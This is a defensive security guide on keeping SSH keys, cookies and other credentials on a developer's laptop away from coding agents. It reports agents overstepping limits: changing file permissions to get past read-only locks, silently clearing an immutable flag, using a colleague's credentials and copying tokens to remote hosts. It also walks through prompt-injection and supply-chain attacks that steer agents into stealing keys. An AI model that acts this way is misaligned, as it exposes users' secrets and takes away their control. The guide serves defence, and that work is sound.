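# Protecting SSH private keys and browser cookies from coding agents on your own machine

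## Why a coding agent can read your keys and cookies

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs shell commands to finish a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Many developers run one directly on their own computer, which also holds their SSH keys (files that let them log in to servers and code hosts without a password) and the browser cookies that keep them logged in to their email and cloud accounts. Programming tasks rarely need these, but the agent can usually read them, more because of how operating systems treat programs than because of how language models work.

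Suppose a developer, Dana, keeps the code of a web shop in `~/projects/shop`, where `~` stands for her home directory. One test fails, and she asks the agent to fix it. The agent has to read the test and the code behind it, run the test, change a few lines and perhaps install a missing package. It doesn't need Dana's SSH private key or her browser profile, but both are in the same home directory. She uses the key, `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, to push code to GitHub and log in to the shop's server. The browser profile is the directory where the browser keeps her cookies, saved passwords and history.

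### File permissions separate accounts, not programs

On Linux and macOS, every running program, or process, has a user ID, and every file has an owner. When a process tries to open a file, the operating system compares the two and checks the file's mode, three digits that set what the owner, the file's group and everyone else may do. An SSH private key normally has mode 600, which lets the owner read and write it and gives other ordinary accounts no access. Windows restricts files by account in much the same way, using access lists.

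Mode 600 prevents other accounts on the machine from opening Dana's key, whether the account belongs to a colleague or a web server. But the agent runs under Dana's account, because Dana started it, and every process it starts inherits her user ID. As the blog post *Your coding agent has your keys* points out, Unix permissions do not distinguish between Dana and an agent at the terminal. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) concludes that an agent on a personal laptop could both reach the user's secrets and logins and use them.

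A stricter file mode does not help much, since the file's owner can always change it back, and agents do this readily. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions off midway and had another model play the user and supply the command output from that point. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. The three models tested got around the lock in 87% to 94% of runs, often by changing the permissions. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found that macOS had marked the file as immutable, cleared the mark and carried on without telling the user. The lock in this scenario blocked writing, not reading, but a file's owner can remove either restriction.

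### The routes from an agent to a file

To open a file, the model has to write a request, which the agent program or something that program has started carries out. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* describes two paths: built-in file tools, which run inside the agent's process, and the shell, including whatever the shell starts. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code adds helper programs that run alongside the agent. The most important are MCP servers, which offer the agent extra tools, such as database queries or browser control, through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. Hooks, another kind, are commands that the user has set to run automatically at certain moments, such as after every edit.

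| Route | In Dana's project | What opens the file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in file tool | The agent reads the failing test | The agent program itself |
| Shell command | The agent searches the project with `grep` | The command the model wrote |
| Child process | The test runner loads the shop's code; an installer runs a package's setup script | Whatever the command happens to start |
| Helper program | An MCP server queries the test database; a hook reformats an edited file | A separate program outside the agent's shell |

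All of these normally run under Dana's account, so any of them could open `id_ed25519`. The distinction matters because each protection covers only some of these routes. In Claude Code, permission rules (checks that the agent program makes before it runs a tool) govern the file tools. A sandbox (limits that the operating system enforces on a running process) covers shell commands and their children. Local MCP servers and command hooks run outside the sandbox and, in Anthropic's words, "run with your full access". According to the University of Vermont, the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads. The sandbox is also off by default, and when it is turned on, its default settings still let commands read credential files.

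Child processes are the easiest to overlook. A rule that inspects the text of a command allows `pytest`, a common Python test runner. But pytest imports the project's own modules, as *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) points out, so permission to run the tests is also permission to run whatever code the repository contains.

### What a key and a cookie prove

An SSH private key is the secret half of a key pair. Dana has placed the public half on GitHub and on the shop's server. When she logs in, her machine uses the private key to sign data specific to that connection, and the server checks the signature against the public half. Her machine never sends the private key itself. The signature proves that whoever is logging in can use the key, and the server treats them as Dana. If she has set a passphrase, the file on disk is encrypted and a thief needs the passphrase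 too. Otherwise, anyone who copies the file can use the key.

A session cookie is a value that a website stores in the browser after a login. The browser sends it back with each later request, and the site treats those requests as coming from the logged-in user. The cookie proves only that a login took place and that the sender has the value. Because the login is already over, a thief who presents the cookie usually faces neither the password prompt nor the second factor. An ordinary session cookie is not tied to one machine, but other credentials can be. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for hardware-bound agent logins, describes a scheme that binds an access token to a key held by the client, so that a stolen token is useless without that key.

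Someone who has copied Dana's unencrypted private key can log in from any machine at any time, until she removes the matching public key from every server that accepts it. If they can use the key but not copy it, they have to act through her computer while it is on and the key is unlocked.

The usual way to let a program use a key without holding it is ssh-agent, a background program unrelated to AI. It keeps unlocked keys in memory and signs login requests for other programs. *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets* recommends this arrangement because a coding agent can get signatures without seeing the key. The post also acknowledges that everything running under the account has the same access, so a rogue process can request signatures too. A logged-in browser presents a similar problem, since a program that can control it can act as Dana on her websites without reading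 any cookies.

If an agent uses Dana's key or cookies without copying them, its access is easier to end, because Dana can stop ssh-agent or close the browser. But the agent can still do serious harm with one login to the shop's server. It could delete the orders database, or add a stranger's public key to the list the server accepts, which would let the stranger log in without Dana's key.

### How a read comes about

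#### The agent looks for a way round an obstacle

If the failing test needs a staging database and the login is refused, a careful agent would stop and ask Dana. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that instead began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens after an authentication error. The company's internal incident log also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Lim and Neo cite a comparable case from OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote host to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

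How often this happens depends heavily on the setting. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the user's own credential no longer works and a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of every 100 runs. They might have used it more often if they had always found it, but in some runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios designed to draw out overreach, recorded unauthorised extra actions on 19.51% of harmless tasks. For one of those tasks, a database migration, the paper shows four pairings of agent and model, and all four leaked production credentials. Scenarios built to provoke a behaviour overstate how often Dana would meet it, so neither figure is a forecast for her project.

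The rate also changes with each model release, and sometimes rises. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its successor, GPT-6 Astra, drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Written instructions help some models more than others. When Lim and Neo repeated the read-only scenario with an explicit rule against touching such files, two of the models completely stopped bypassing the lock, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 runs.

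#### Injected text steers it

Prompt injection steers an agent into acting against its user through text the agent reads. Bouras and colleagues open with a case close to Dana's. A developer asks an agent to fix failing tests, and a test file planted by an attacker prints an official-looking note telling the agent to replace a signing key in the source code. An attacker could use the same method to request the contents of `~/.ssh`. The text can be in a README, an instruction file, a source comment or the output of any command. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can also arrive while the agent is working, in error messages from a service the agent is debugging.

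Test results range widely. In Bouras and colleagues' experiments, the injected action went through in 33 to 47 of 75 runs when the agents had unrestricted authority or a single policy for the whole task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's current models in auto mode, where a second model reviews each action. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. The two studies used different attacks and safeguards. The zero also comes from 72 prepared scenarios tuned against an older Claude model, so it is weaker evidence of safety against an attacker who keeps adjusting the text until something works.

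#### A package does the reading

An attacker can sometimes gain access to your files without the model issuing any command to read them. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes two attempts to attack Cursor. In the first, the researchers put a hostile command in a GitHub issue, and Cursor detected it and refused to run it. In the second, they hid the command in the setup script of a Python package and opened a pull request that added the package to the project. When asked to review open pull requests, Cursor installed the dependencies to test the change. Installing the package ran the script, which gave the researchers control of the machine.

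Widely used packages can also become dangerous. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about four million downloads a week, appeared on the npm package registry on 26 August 2025 with a script that ran after installation. If Dana's agent installs a package like this to get her test running, the script can open her key under her account, even if the model behaves perfectly. The same would happen if Dana typed the install command herself.

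Approval prompts are a weak safeguard against any of this. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the prompts Claude Code shows them. It also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which it had swapped one prompt for a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be at home, and Anthropic was arguing for automatic review. Even an attentive Dana would see only the command, and an install command for a poisoned package can look exactly like one for a harmless package.

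### Reading and sending out

To steal a credential, an attacker needs some process to read it and then something to send the contents off the machine. The second step is called exfiltration. An attack can fail at either step, so Fu and colleagues record them separately when they score an attack. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues for limits on both files and network connections, using SSH keys as its example. An agent with unrestricted network access could send the keys out, and one with unrestricted file access could escape its sandbox and regain network access.

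The sending step is the harder of the two to block, because programming needs the network and Dana can name the few files that hold her keys much more easily than she can list every way data could leave her machine. Her agent fetches packages and may push code, and any permitted destination that accepts uploads could receive stolen data. *Agent Authenticator* lists a 2025 incident in which a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The data left through GitHub, which most developers would have to allow.

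Keys and cookies can also leave your computer without an attacker. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* states that the files Claude Code reads go to Anthropic or another configured model provider, with or without a sandbox. If the agent opens `id_ed25519` while investigating a failed login, the key has already left the computer, and the cautious response is to replace it. An attacker who only needs to use the key on your computer doesn't have to read the key file or send it elsewhere, because a request to ssh-agent produces a valid login.

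## Listing the credentials an agent can read

Before Dana can hide anything from the agent, she needs a list of the credentials her account can read. She should make it herself in an ordinary terminal. If she asks the agent to make the list, any secret it reads goes to the model provider, and a copy usually stays in the session transcript on her disk.

The list should include each credential's location and what it gives access to, but not the secret itself, so names are usually enough. `ls -la ~/.ssh` shows which keys exist. `ssh-keygen -y -f ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` prints a key's public half, and prompts for a passphrase first if the key has one. `bash -c 'compgen -e'` prints the names of environment variables without their values. This last command should run in the terminal where the agent is started, because the agent inherits the variables set there.

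The table gives the usual locations, which vary with versions and settings. On Windows, `~` stands for your home folder, such as `C:\Users\dana`. The third column applies to any program running under Dana's account, including the agent.

| Store | Usual location on macOS, Linux and Windows | Readable without a prompt? | Usable from another machine? | How to revoke it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
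| SSH private key without a passphrase | `~/.ssh` on all three | Yes | Yes | Remove its public half from every server and code host that accepts it |
| SSH private key with a passphrase | `~/.ssh` on all three | Only in encrypted form | Only with the passphrase | As above |
| Saved git passwords and tokens | macOS: Keychain. Linux: `~/.git-credentials` or a keyring. Windows: Credential Manager | Usually, by asking git | Yes | Delete the token on the code host |
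| GitHub command-line (`gh`) token | System keychain, or else `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` (Windows: `%AppData%\GitHub CLI\hosts.yml`) | Usually, by asking `gh` | Yes | Revoke GitHub CLI's access in GitHub's settings |
| Cloud command-line logins | `~/.aws`, `~/.azure`, `~/.config/gcloud` (Windows: `%APPDATA%\gcloud`) | Usually | Usually; temporary ones expire | Deactivate the key or end the session with the cloud provider |
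| Kubernetes logins | `~/.kube/config` on all three | Usually | If the cluster is reachable from there | Delete the token or remove the user's permissions; a client certificate stays valid until it expires |
| Package-registry tokens | `~/.npmrc`, `~/.pypirc` on all three | Yes | Yes | Delete the token in the registry account |
| `.env` files | The project directory | Yes | Usually | Replace each value at the service that issued it |
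| Environment variables | Running programs; often set in `~/.zshrc` or `~/.bashrc`, or in Windows user settings | Yes | Usually | As above |
| Shell history | `~/.zsh_history`, `~/.bash_history`; for PowerShell, `ConsoleHost_history.txt` under `%APPDATA%` | Yes | Usually | As above |
| System keychain | macOS Keychain, GNOME Keyring or KWallet, Windows Credential Manager | Linux and Windows: usually, once Dana has logged in. macOS: often prompts | Usually, once read | As above, for each item |
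| The agent's own login | Claude Code: Keychain on macOS, `~/.claude/.credentials.json` elsewhere. Codex: `~/.codex/auth.json` or the keychain | Usually | Usually | End the session in the AI provider's account settings |
| MCP settings | `~/.claude.json`, `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, `.mcp.json` in the project | Yes | Usually | Replace each key at its issuer |
| Agent transcripts | `~/.claude/projects`, `~/.codex/sessions` | Yes | Usually | As above |
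| Saved approvals | `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project, `~/.claude/settings.json` | Yes | Usually | As above |
| Browser profile (Chrome) | macOS: `~/Library/Application Support/Google/Chrome`. Linux: `~/.config/google-chrome`. Windows: `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Google\Chrome\User Data` | The files, yes; encryption of cookies varies | Usually, for session cookies | Log out of all sessions on each site |

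Most of these credentials are what *Agent Authenticator* calls bearer secrets, which anyone who holds them can use from any machine. Moving a token from a plain file to the system keychain protects it from malware that only searches files. It gives much less protection against a program that requests the token from the keychain, `gh` or git.

`.env` files, saved approvals and some MCP settings can be inside the project, which the agent has to read to do its job. Hiding `~/.ssh` and the rest of the home directory would therefore leave them exposed.

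### Secrets in the agent's own files

Suppose the agent needs to run a database migration and puts the staging password in the command. Claude Code asks for permission, and Dana chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". If Claude Code saves the exact command rather than a general pattern, the password is stored in plain text in `.claude/settings.local.json`. The transcript may well contain it too. A later session, or any test the agent runs, can read the password there even if Dana has since restricted access to the file it came from.

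*37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026) describes the cleanup of a settings file where 37 credentials had collected among the approved commands. Apiiro, which sells application security products, looked for the same problem on public GitHub in early November 2026. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, the company found 104,185 copies of the project settings file, of which 1,122, or about 1.1%, held at least one real secret. The 1,379 distinct secrets in these files included 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 Amazon cloud keys. When Apiiro added older versions of the file, shared settings files and transcripts that people had committed, the total rose to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

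Unlike Apiiro, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, tested whether the credentials still worked. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian counted everything uploaded since January 2025, including files later deleted. GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials, 5,343 of which worked when it detected them. New leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian didn't know why.

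Both counts cover only published files, so they don't measure how many private laptops have such a file, but they do show how secrets get into it. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code tells git to ignore the file when it creates one. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 of the leaked secrets, and every one was in a permission rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains how Cherny and GitGuardian could both be partly right. Claude Code adds the ignore rule to the developer's personal git settings, so the rule doesn't protect a clone on another machine, a folder that only later becomes a repository, or a file someone has already committed. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*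 recommends adding a line to each project's own `.gitignore`, which is copied along with the code.

The settings file can also leak through published packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a scan of about 46,500 npm packages by the security firm Lakera. Lakera found the file in 428 of the packages, and 33 copies held live credentials.

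Scanners that search files for secrets help with this part of the inventory, but they miss a lot. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, the popular free scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, while 215 got past both. These tools look mainly for recognisable formats, such as the prefix that a provider puts on its keys, so they can miss a database password that is an ordinary word in the middle of a command. Dana should therefore read the saved approvals file herself, which is usually short enough to make this practical.

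She should also check the agent's instruction files and MCP settings. Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` describe the project's conventions. The agent reads them at the start of every session, so a secret in one of them goes straight into the model's context, as Radware's *The New .env* points out. MCP settings often hold keys because many servers need them. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) partly blames popular setup guides, which often tell users to paste keys directly into the configuration.

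### How many secrets a machine holds

The most quoted figure, an average of 150 secrets per developer laptop, comes from GitGuardian's *Extending our mission with developer endpoint protection*. It announces a product for finding secrets on laptops and uses data from the product's early customers, but doesn't give the number of laptops. GitGuardian's chief executive, Eric Fourrier, told Express Computer that private keys made up 38% of the unique secrets, and credentials for cloud services, identity providers and secret managers another 22%.

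Fourrier also said that 40% of secrets were in AI directories or logs. According to the announcement, however, around 40% of "high and critical" secrets were in AI tool directories and log files. This narrower claim is safer to repeat. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers' machines. Do you?* treats the data as a serious warning but cautions against applying the figures to every developer machine.

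A different dataset suggests that a typical machine holds far fewer than 150. In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spreads through npm packages, stole secrets from thousands of machines and published them. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 of these machines and found 33,185 unique secrets. SC Media reports that about 70% of the machines held 10 secrets or fewer, and 5% held more than 100. However, 59% of the machines were servers that build and test code automatically rather than personal computers, and the worm may not have found every secret.

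The two results can both be true because a few extreme machines can greatly raise an average. One laptop at a large European telecom company held about 2,000 secrets, according to SecurityBrief UK. GitGuardian classed 10 of them as critical, and seven still worked. Of the 33,185 secrets the worm collected, 3,760 were valid when GitGuardian tested them. If Dana's first scan returns a hundred results, many will probably no longer work, and her job is to find the few that matter.

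### Thefts from developer machines

Thieves want much the same list, and in the August 2025 attack on Nx, known as s1ngularity, they tried to get coding agents to produce it. According to the Nx team's account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the attackers opened a pull request whose title contained shell commands, and an automated check on the repository ran them. That eventually gave the attackers the token for publishing Nx to npm, and for about four hours they distributed versions with a malicious install script.

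The script collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started them with their approval checks switched off, and prompted them to list files that might contain something valuable. It then uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools this way.

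The agents were of limited use to the attackers. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, draws on data from more than a thousand of the 1,700 or so victims. About half had at least one of the three agents installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini's default settings confined it to its working directory. This is some real-world evidence that limiting what an agent can read helps. Other runs failed for reasons such as an account without credit, and some searched only Nx's own directory and returned harmless files. The agents' searches led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases, and the roughly 20,000 files taken contained fewer than 100 unique working secrets.

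GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) has a similar result. The script tried to use an agent on 366 machines, but got the list it requested on only 95. GitGuardian attributes much of this to agents refusing, though Wiz's data suggest that broken setups also played a large part. The attack used the agents available in August 2025, and the attackers were still rewriting their prompt as it went on, so Dana shouldn't rely on a similar failure rate now.

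The ordinary part of the script did more damage. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets from 1,079 machines, and about half still worked. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make their victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, which exposed another 82,901 secrets, 11,168 of them valid. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories.

Attacks on developer machines continued through 2026:

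- In June, attackers compromised 32 Red Hat npm packages and, two days later, 57 more. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) explains that they had hijacked the build system, so the Red Hat packages carried valid certificates of origin.
- In August, according to Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, one compromised GitHub account was enough to spread credential-stealing malware across hundreds of packages.
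- In October, Shai-Hulud reached the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolation. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) notes that Tensorlake's sandbox gave no protection, because the malware ran when developers installed the package on their own machines. It looked for npm and GitHub tokens, browser profiles and the configuration files of AI tools.
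- Later that month, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace that Cursor uses, and stayed there for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) puts the number of affected Cursor users at 5,000 at most.

The tampered extension added the attacker's public key to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, the list of keys that can be used to log in to the machine, but didn't take any SSH keys. It also reported the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, so that the attacker would know which machines were worth logging in to. Dana's inventory should therefore include `authorized_keys`, and she should be able to account for every line in it.

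A malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension, targeted SSH keys, `.env` files, cloud credentials, package tokens and active sessions of the 1Password command-line tool. A password manager gives less protection while it is unlocked.

These programs mostly search known file paths, and their lists keep growing. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) includes AI tool configurations among the places the worm now searches. Infostealers, malware that collects credentials from infected computers, now take coding agents' files too. Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* lists several families that do this, including Remus, which looks for Claude, Cursor and OpenCode, and Amatera, which looks for Cline and Continue. Rubín works for Gen, which sells antivirus software. Over three months, Gen's products detected these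 two families among tens of thousands of Windows users, though a detection is not a successful infection, and some users may appear in both counts.

Rubín gives a convincing explanation of why this spreads so fast, whatever the exact numbers are. Many infostealers download their list of target paths from the operator, who can then target another agent's files with a single configuration change. The files are also useful together, because a token gives access to an account and the transcripts beside it may reveal what the account is for, which servers exist and who works on them.

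### Ranking what you find

Express Computer recommends ranking credentials by what they grant access to, not by where they are stored. A password in an obscure log file can matter more than a key in `~/.ssh`. The s1ngularity attack suggests putting credentials that lead to other credentials at the top. Dana's `gh` token probably covers every private repository she can reach, and any of those may contain more secrets. A cloud administrator's key can create new keys, and an email login can reset passwords elsewhere.

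Credentials that let someone change what other people run, such as a package-publishing token, come next. Dana's SSH key also belongs near the top because it gives access to both the shop's server and its code. The staging password is less urgent unless someone has reused it in production. A paid API key with a low spending limit can wait, since a thief could do little beyond running up a small bill.

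Within each level, credentials that never expire and work from anywhere should come first. Dana should keep a credential on the list even if a scanner couldn't confirm that it works. GitGuardian found that teams that act only on confirmed secrets miss 46% of the critical ones, because many types of secret have no automatic test.

The easiest credentials to remove are those nobody uses any more, like a token for an old client or a key for a server that Dana no longer manages. They may not expire on their own. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had been valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Dana should cancel each credential with its issuer before she deletes the local copy, because without the copy she may lose track of which one to cancel.

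After that, she can remove powerful credentials she needs only occasionally, and log in again when she needs them. Then she can delete the stray copies in saved approvals, instruction files, transcripts and shell history. If a copy has left the machine, for instance in a commit, Apiiro advises replacing the credential before cleaning up, because deleted files survive in git history, forks and clones. To prevent new copies, Apiiro recommends putting secrets in environment variables and using the variable's name in commands. This keeps the value out of saved approvals, but the agent can still read the variable.

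### If something may have read a credential

If only the agent opened `id_ed25519`, and nothing else looks wrong, Dana can replace that one key and delete the transcript. If a malicious package or extension may have run, she should assume it took everything in the table that was readable without a prompt.

In that case she should act quickly, since GitGuardian reports that attackers were using credentials within two to four hours of the Nx theft. But revoking a token from the infected machine can make matters worse. The malware in the Tensorlake package watched the GitHub tokens it had stolen, and in some circumstances the revocation of one could trigger code designed to wipe the victim's home directory. This order reduces that risk:

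1. Disconnect the computer from the network and shut it down. Malware cannot wipe a disk while the machine is off, but it may start again at the next boot, so Dana should do everything else from a clean device.
2. Secure the accounts that can reset others, such as email and the password manager. She should change the passwords and log out every existing session, because a new password doesn't always invalidate a stolen session cookie.
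3. Revoke code-host tokens, package-publishing tokens and cloud keys. Then look for anything an intruder may have added with them, such as new access keys, new users or unfamiliar package releases.
4. Replace the SSH keys. Dana makes a new pair on the clean device and adds its public half to GitHub and the shop's server. She then removes the old public half from both, and from anywhere else that accepts it. If the old key was her only way into the server, she may need the hosting company's web console.
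5. Replace the remaining database passwords and API keys, including those in `.env` files, MCP settings and transcripts, and end the agent's own login sessions.
6. Reinstall the computer before putting any new credentials on it.

Deleting the old private key from the laptop doesn't disable a stolen copy. Removing the public key from the server's `authorized_keys` blocks new logins with that key but doesn't close open connections, so Dana should end those as well. She should also check that file for lines she doesn't recognise, because a key an intruder added would still work.

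A developer whose tokens are stolen shouldn't wait for GitHub or anyone else to revoke them. After the s1ngularity attack, Wiz found that almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories that exposed them. GitHub later revoked most of them, but over 40% of the stolen npm tokens were still valid when Wiz published its analysis.

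## How blocking reads of ~/.ssh works

Dana can cancel the credentials she no longer uses, but she needs her SSH key every day, so it has to stay on the laptop. To keep the agent from reading it, she could tell the model to leave `~/.ssh` alone or add a permission rule that denies reading it. She could also set up a read block, a sandbox rule that makes the operating system stop the agent's commands from reading the key. The read block is the strongest of the three and the instruction is the weakest, but in Claude Code the read block doesn't cover the built-in file tools, so Dana needs a permission rule as well.

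### Instructions to the model

An instruction is text that the model receives along with its task, often from a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or from the system prompt (the standing text before the user's request). Nothing checks whether the model follows it. Anthropic's permissions documentation says that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

Fu and colleagues measured how much such text helps in CARI, their study of malicious instructions that arrive in error messages. They wrote a small to-do application in Python, Go, Java and Rust, and gave an agent an ordinary task on it, such as repairing a failing test. The attacker controlled only the application's backend service. When the agent's test hit a particular failure, the backend returned an error message that presented an unrelated action as part of the repair. The study used ten such actions,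 including installing an untrusted package and sending an SSH private key to a web address. The keys were fake, the researchers owned the address, and a theft counted only if the exact key arrived there.

Against a bare research agent with no defence, the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 runs across five models, and the SSH key theft succeeded in 294 of 300. The key theft also worked in commercial products, succeeding in 14 of 15 runs with GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and 9 of 15 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

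The researchers then tried two defences in the system prompt of the research agent. In one, they gave a general warning that test failures and tool output might contain unsafe instructions, and asked the model to reject harmful requests. In the other, they set an explicit policy that restricted particular kinds of action, including reading secrets and sending data out, and took priority over everything else. They paired every attack with a legitimate task that needed a similar ability, to see how much each defence interfered with legitimate work.

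| Defence and model | SSH key thefts that succeeded | Legitimate SSH tasks completed | All attacks that succeeded | All legitimate tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning, GPT-5.4-mini | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Explicit policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
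| Explicit policy, GPT-5.4-mini | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning did not measurably protect the SSH key. The explicit policy stopped all 30 thefts, but it also made the agents refuse a lot of legitimate work, and GPT-5.4-mini became nearly useless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still installed the attacker's package in 6 of 15 runs under this policy. The package's install script could take Dana's key even if the model never read `~/.ssh`.

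The results also depended heavily on where the malicious text appeared and how it was worded. For three of the attacks, the researchers placed identical text in different parts of the workflow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on the text in 2.2% of runs when it was in a project document and in 97.8% when it came back as an error message. In the commercial products, an attack that tried to add the attacker's key to a list of accepted SSH keys failed every time. After the researchers reworded it, it succeeded in 5 of 15 runs in Codex and 6 of 15 in Claude Code. A policy that stops an attack may therefore fail when the attack is reworded.

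Both models are older than the ones Dana would probably choose today, so these rates may be too high for her. The instruction is still worth writing because it takes almost no effort and could keep the agent from opening the key without being asked while it investigates a failed login. But she shouldn't rely on it to stop an attacker.

### Permission rules

The agent program, not the model, enforces permission rules. Before running a tool call from the model, it compares the call with its rules and blocks it if a deny rule matches. This works well for the built-in file tools because the call contains the path. If Dana denies reads under `~/.ssh` and the model calls a tool to read `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, Claude Code doesn't open the file.

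A shell command request contains only a line of text, so the program has to work out from that text which files the command will open. The command `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` names the file, but `pytest` names none, and the files it opens depend on the repository's code, which hasn't run yet. Better text matching can't solve this because the text doesn't contain the information.

Anthropic's documentation says that a rule about a shell command covers the form of the command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, which explains the locked-down Claude Code settings shipped with the Magpie agent framework, calls such rules advisory. They can catch a clumsy injection, but a determined attacker can get past them.

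Claude Code also won't always ask Dana before running a command she hasn't written a rule for. It treats a fixed set of commands, including `cat` and `grep`, as read-only and normally runs them without a prompt in every permission mode. In auto mode, the reviewing model may check them first, but in the other modes, a command that prints her private key could run before she sees it.

### Read blocks

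A read block is checked when a program tries to open a file. The program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. `cat`, a Python test and an install script all make the same kind of request. The kernel also applies the limits to every process that the command starts. Because the block applies to the path `~/.ssh` and not to particular commands, the user doesn't have to predict which commands might read the key.

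The drawback is that the kernel blocks reads of the key regardless of their purpose, so the sandbox stops a `git push` that needs the key as well as a program trying to steal it.

#### macOS: Seatbelt refuses the call

Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS, and both Claude Code and Codex use it. An attempt to read Dana's key goes like this:

1. Before running a command, the agent program writes a profile, a set of rules that might allow reading in general but deny it under `/Users/dana/.ssh`.
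2. It starts the command through `sandbox-exec`, a macOS tool that attaches the profile to the new process.
3. The command asks the kernel to open `/Users/dana/.ssh/id_ed25519`.
4. The kernel checks the path against the profile and refuses.
5. The command reports "Operation not permitted".

Apache Magpie attributes the wording of the error to Seatbelt rejecting the call before the filesystem driver runs. When an ordinary file mode blocks a read, the error is "Permission denied", so Dana can usually tell from the message what stopped the read. `ls -a ~` can still list `.ssh`, but commands in the sandbox can't read the key inside.

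#### Linux: bubblewrap builds a different file tree

On Linux, the files a process can see depend on its mounts, which attach storage to places in the file tree. Linux can give a process a private set of mounts, called a mount namespace. Bubblewrap is a small program that creates a mount namespace, arranges its mounts and starts a command inside it. According to its Arch Linux manual page, *BWRAP(1)*, it also needs a user namespace unless the administrator has installed it to run with root privileges. Some systems restrict user namespaces, which is a common reason Linux sandboxes fail to start.

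For a typical read block, the steps are:

1. Bubblewrap creates the new namespace.
2. It attaches the computer's whole file tree there, read-only.
3. It attaches the project directory again, this time with write access.
4. It covers `~/.ssh` with a tmpfs, an empty temporary filesystem held in memory.
5. It starts the command.

When the command tries to open `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the kernel follows the path into the empty directory, finds nothing, and returns the error "No such file or directory". The real key is still on the disk, and Dana can use it as usual in her own terminal. An agent that gets this error may reasonably conclude that she has no key and offer to create one.

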